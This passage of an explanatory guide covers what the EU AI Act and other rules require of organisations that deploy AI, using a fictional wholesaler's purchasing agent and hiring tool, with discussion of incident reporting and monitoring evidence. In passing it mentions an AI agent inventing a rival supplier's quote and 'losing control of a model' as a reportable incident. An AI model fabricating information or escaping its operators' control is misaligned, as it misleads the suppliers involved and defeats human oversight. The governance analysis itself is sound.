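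Even with all that effort, the bank would learn little about an honest shopkeeper who found the agent's questions baffling and opened an account elsewhere. To learn about such cases, it could phone a few people each week who abandoned their applications. The bank would also have trouble finding a fault that affects every bank using the same product, such as misreading one country's company registrations. If it has only two customers a month from that country, the errors may look like isolated mistakes. The vendor could find the pattern by comparing results across banks, and the bank's best chance of hearing about it is the incident-notice clause in its contract.

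## What does the law require of an organisation that uses AI?

The EU's AI Act does not require Pellworth to monitor its purchasing agent, even if Pellworth is an EU company. If the firm bought a tool that ranked job applicants, it would have to monitor that tool from December 2027. The Act classifies systems mostly by purpose, so an agent that spends millions of euros a year can be subject to fewer rules than software that sorts CVs.

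The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU rules.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

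Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, later copies of the same design stay exempt until the provider changes the design significantly. Pellworth could buy the tool in 2029 and have none of a high-risk deployer's duties. Whether a new language model inside the tool counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

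### What a deployer must do

Article 26 of the Act lists the deployer's duties. The table summarises the official text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The examples are based on the assumption that the law covers Pellworth's hiring tool.

| Duty in Article 26 | What it could mean at Pellworth |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Nobody uses a tool meant for warehouse jobs to choose an accountant |
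| Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | A recruiter has time to read CVs and can reject the tool's ranking |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it | The job description lists only what the job needs |
| Monitor the system on the basis of its instructions | The recruiter compares accepted and rejected applicants |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | The IT manager copies the logs into Pellworth's own store |
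| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them | Staff learn about the tool before it ranks them for promotion |
| Tell people when the system helps make decisions about them | Every applicant receives a notice |
| Report risks and serious incidents, and suspend a system that may present a risk | The recruiter can switch the tool off |

A public authority must also check that the system is in an EU database, and may not use it if it isn't. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

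Pellworth already does much of this for its purchasing agent, but it would have to change some practices for a hiring tool. For example, it deletes the traces of ordinary emails after 90 days, but the six-month rule would require it to keep a hiring tool's logs for longer. The rule covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it would not apply to logs that the vendor holds and refuses to share.

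The monitoring duty is vague. Article 26 doesn't mention random samples, error rates or how often anyone should look. If the provider's instructions call for a monthly comparison of rejected and accepted applicants, the recruiter has a specific task, but if they only advise contacting support when something seems wrong, Pellworth could comply and learn almost nothing. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, which could help.

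Article 26 also lacks a right to appeal like the one platforms have come to offer. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not a right to have someone else reconsider them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer by letting people ask for human involvement and contest the result when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them.

A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-cap" companies, which probably include Pellworth with its 400 staff. If Pellworth's turnover were €80 million, its largest possible fine under that limit would be €2.4 million.

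### What the provider must do, and who reports an incident

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale. Some of this data may come from deployers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

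Article 73 applies to serious incidents. The Act's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Omnibus did not change the start date of Articles 72 and 73. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the postponed rules begin.

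Suppose Pellworth's recruiter notices that the hiring tool gives low scores to almost everyone with a career gap, which excludes many women who have had children. This may be unlawful discrimination, and therefore a serious incident. She suspends the tool and immediately tells the provider, then any importer or distributor and the national authority that enforces the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident once it finds a likely link between the tool and the harm, and no later than 15 days after it (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

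The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, such as by replacing the faulty version.

If the recruiter can't reach the provider, Pellworth takes on the provider's duty to report. The Commission released draft guidance on reporting serious incidents on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), almost two months after the deadline in the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft counts a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. A small firm should therefore check before it buys a tool whether the provider answers its incident line at weekends.

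Harle's double payment wouldn't be a serious incident even if the Act treated purchasing agents as high-risk, because the €1,840 overpayment didn't seriously harm anyone. A bad payment that a clerk stopped in time wouldn't be one either, because the definition covers only harm that has happened.

### A hiring tool, a chatbot and an ordering agent

Tools that rank or filter applicants are high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule them, according to the examples in the European Commission's *Employment*. A tool that only files CVs in a searchable database or schedules interviews is exempt, because its task is narrow. A vendor could make an exempt product high-risk by adding a list of the "top 5 candidates", which is another reason to have new features delivered switched off. A tool that profiles individuals is never exempt, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These classifications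 could still change. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the classification guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 were only a draft, open for comment until 23 June.

A firm can also end up with a high-risk system without buying one. Suppose Pellworth's personnel manager asks a general-purpose assistant to rank 80 applicants. This gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, so Pellworth may become its provider under Article 25, with duties to document, test and monitor it. The original provider must then help by providing technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, for example in the assistant's terms. In that case, Pellworth could have to meet its duties without the original provider's help.

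An ordinary customer chatbot, such as the heating firm's assistant, isn't high-risk under the Act. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the eight high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A chatbot that decided who qualified for housing aid would be high-risk, because the Act counts public benefits among essential services. Under Article 50, the provider of an ordinary chatbot must still make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For wrong answers about refunds, ordinary law matters more, as the Canadian ruling against Air Canada showed.

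Purchasing and stock control aren't among the eight areas either. In unusual cases, an ordering agent could fall under the critical-infrastructure category, which covers "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in digital infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, the test is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. An agent that buys pipes for a water company doesn't meet that test.

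An agent that buys the chlorine for drinking water is harder to classify, because the Omnibus excludes systems that only automate work or make it more efficient without affecting safety, but includes any whose failure would endanger health. A hospital's ordering agent could cause a death by failing to order oxygen, yet it seems to fall outside the category because hospital supplies aren't on the list.

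The employment category is more likely to affect a wholesaler. The Commission classes a platform's tool for ranking self-employed workers as high-risk, but not a courier's system for tracking parcels. Pellworth would probably be using a high-risk system if it let its agent choose which self-employed drivers got the next day's deliveries, or if it used AI and the review log to rank its clerks by speed.

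Given how Pellworth uses the agent, the Act requires Pellworth to avoid banned practices and to support its staff's "AI literacy". Article 4 originally required every deployer to ensure that its staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Under the Omnibus, a deployer must take measures to support that understanding, but doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The Act doesn't require Pellworth to keep the agent's traces, review its orders or report its mistakes.

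Pellworth is still responsible under ordinary law for the contracts its agent makes, for false statements to suppliers and for price-fixing. The GDPR applies to the personal data in its traces. National employment law may also limit how Pellworth uses those traces to monitor staff, because the Act lets countries keep rules more favourable to workers, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

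### Rules outside the EU

Other governments have also written rules for deployers, though several of them are only advice.

| Rule | Who it is for | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Businesses whose AI helps decide about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | A risk programme, impact assessments, notices and a chance to appeal | Written as binding law; legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 |
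| Memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), 2025 | US federal agencies | Testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" AI | Yes, but only on agencies |
| US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, 2011 | Banks | Independent validation and continuing monitoring of models | Guidance, which examiners use when they inspect a bank |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits on agents, named people in charge, testing and monitoring | No |
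| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes, but not on ordinary users of AI |

Colorado's legislators postponed their law after failing to agree on changes to it, so a business there should check the current text before relying on a summary of the 2024 version. Unlike Article 26, that version included a right to appeal against a harmful decision, with human review where feasible. In its memorandum, OMB also asks agencies to offer appeals, so a federal office can have more duties than a private firm that runs the same software.

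The 2011 bank guidance predates language models. A bank should check whether the version now in force covers generative AI and agents before it treats an agent as another model to validate. Singapore's framework suits Pellworth's agent best because IMDA wrote it for software that takes actions. Both that framework and the general AI risk management framework from NIST in the United States are voluntary.

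News reports about American "AI safety laws" can mislead an ordinary deployer, because neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a retailer to monitor the chatbot it bought. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Examples include losing control of a model, or the theft of its internal parameters, when this results in death or injury. The RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

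### Do organisations already do what the rules ask?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to answer this using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. They started with 1,365 reports and kept 480 after limiting the period to 2020–2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases they considered irrelevant. Software then searched each report and its accompanying data for signs that someone had followed nine provisions of the AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's framework. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as signs that someone had withdrawn the system.

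In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 24 incidents came to light through an organisation's own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the Act, compared with 5.3% of the other 456.

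The last comparison is partly circular, so it supports internal monitoring less strongly than it appears to. The coding scheme used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of compliance with Article 72, so an incident found by internal monitoring was already likely to count as compliant. The researchers report a statistical test showing that the gap is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but the test can't rule out that the coding scheme produced it. They do acknowledge that 24 cases are few, that firms with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that a public database probably misses problems that firms find and fix quietly.

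The label "non-compliant" is also misleading. It means that the software found no public sign of compliance, and companies seldom publish their monitoring plans. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not started in any of the years studied, and NIST's framework is voluntary, so most of these organisations can't have broken these rules. The researchers have not yet compared the software's results with legal experts' judgements. The study is better evidence that people who read about an AI failure can rarely find out whether anyone was monitoring the system.

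### What incident reports leave out

Even a firm that wants to report a failure would struggle to do so consistently. Sidhu and colleagues compared definitions, monitoring practices and reporting forms from regulators and research groups, and found that they differ on basic points.

Some public databases include near misses, which are events that nearly caused harm, but the AI Act doesn't count them. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely used system does so for AI. At Pellworth, a clerk who stops a duplicate payment just before the bank transfer has found the same fault as one who discovers it a week later, but a definition that excludes near misses would count only the later discovery as an incident.

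It is also unsettled whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. Pellworth, for example, made seven double payments because of one badly worded rule. Counting each payment makes the agent look worse, but reporting them as a single incident hides how long the fault lasted. The Commission's form also asks when an incident ended but doesn't define the end. Pellworth stopped further double payments within a morning, but Harle held the extra money until its next invoice.

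The signs of an incident are also spread among the provider, vendor and deployer, as with Pellworth's mistranslated emails to the French hotel. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They note that some harms can be detected only through reports from the public, and that few researchers have worked on helping people make such reports.

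Their proposed form would suit a small deployer. The first report need only include what the reporter can reasonably know early on, such as which system was involved, roughly how much harm it did and what may have caused it. The reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and adds detail in later reports. Pellworth would have estimated the overpayment at €1,960 in its first report on Harle and corrected this to €1,840 in its second.

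### Monitoring or paperwork?

Critics of mandatory monitoring can point out that the EU itself acknowledged in the Omnibus that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, and weakened the AI-literacy duty partly because of the cost to smaller firms. A firm could also satisfy much of Article 26 by naming a trained overseer, storing six months of logs and filing a monthly note that the tool was working normally, without reviewing any rejected CVs. Green found the same weakness in rules on human oversight.

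The opposing argument is that organisations monitor too little when their mistakes mainly harm other people. Pellworth has a good reason to look for double payments, because it loses the money. But if its hiring tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, Pellworth hires somebody else and probably never finds out, and the applicant can't easily find out either. Organisations can also lack the means to monitor. In the hospital survey by Chang and colleagues, independent hospitals were much less likely to have tested their models than those in larger systems, probably in part because they had less money and fewer staff. A legal duty alone wouldn't provide the money or staff they need.

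The case for a legal duty is strongest where the people harmed can't see the mistake and the organisation doesn't suffer from it. Annex III of the EU AI Act follows this pattern fairly well in hiring, credit and public benefits, but less well in purchasing. A supplier may never learn that an AI agent invented a rival's quote, yet the Act doesn't require monitoring in such cases.

Monitoring is also easier to fake than giving notice or keeping logs. An applicant knows whether she received a notice that AI had ranked her, and an inspector can ask to see a log from five months ago. But a report of "no problems found" looks the same whether someone searched carefully or not at all. The Commission's guidelines could address this by asking deployers to record how many decisions a person made again without seeing the tool's answer, and how many of those decisions differed from the tool's.

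At Pellworth, a recruiter could reread 30 rejected CVs a month in two and a half hours, at five minutes each. If 10% of the tool's rejections were wrong and she recognised every mistake, the chance of her finding none in a month's sample would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). An inspector could reread the same 30 CVs to check her work.
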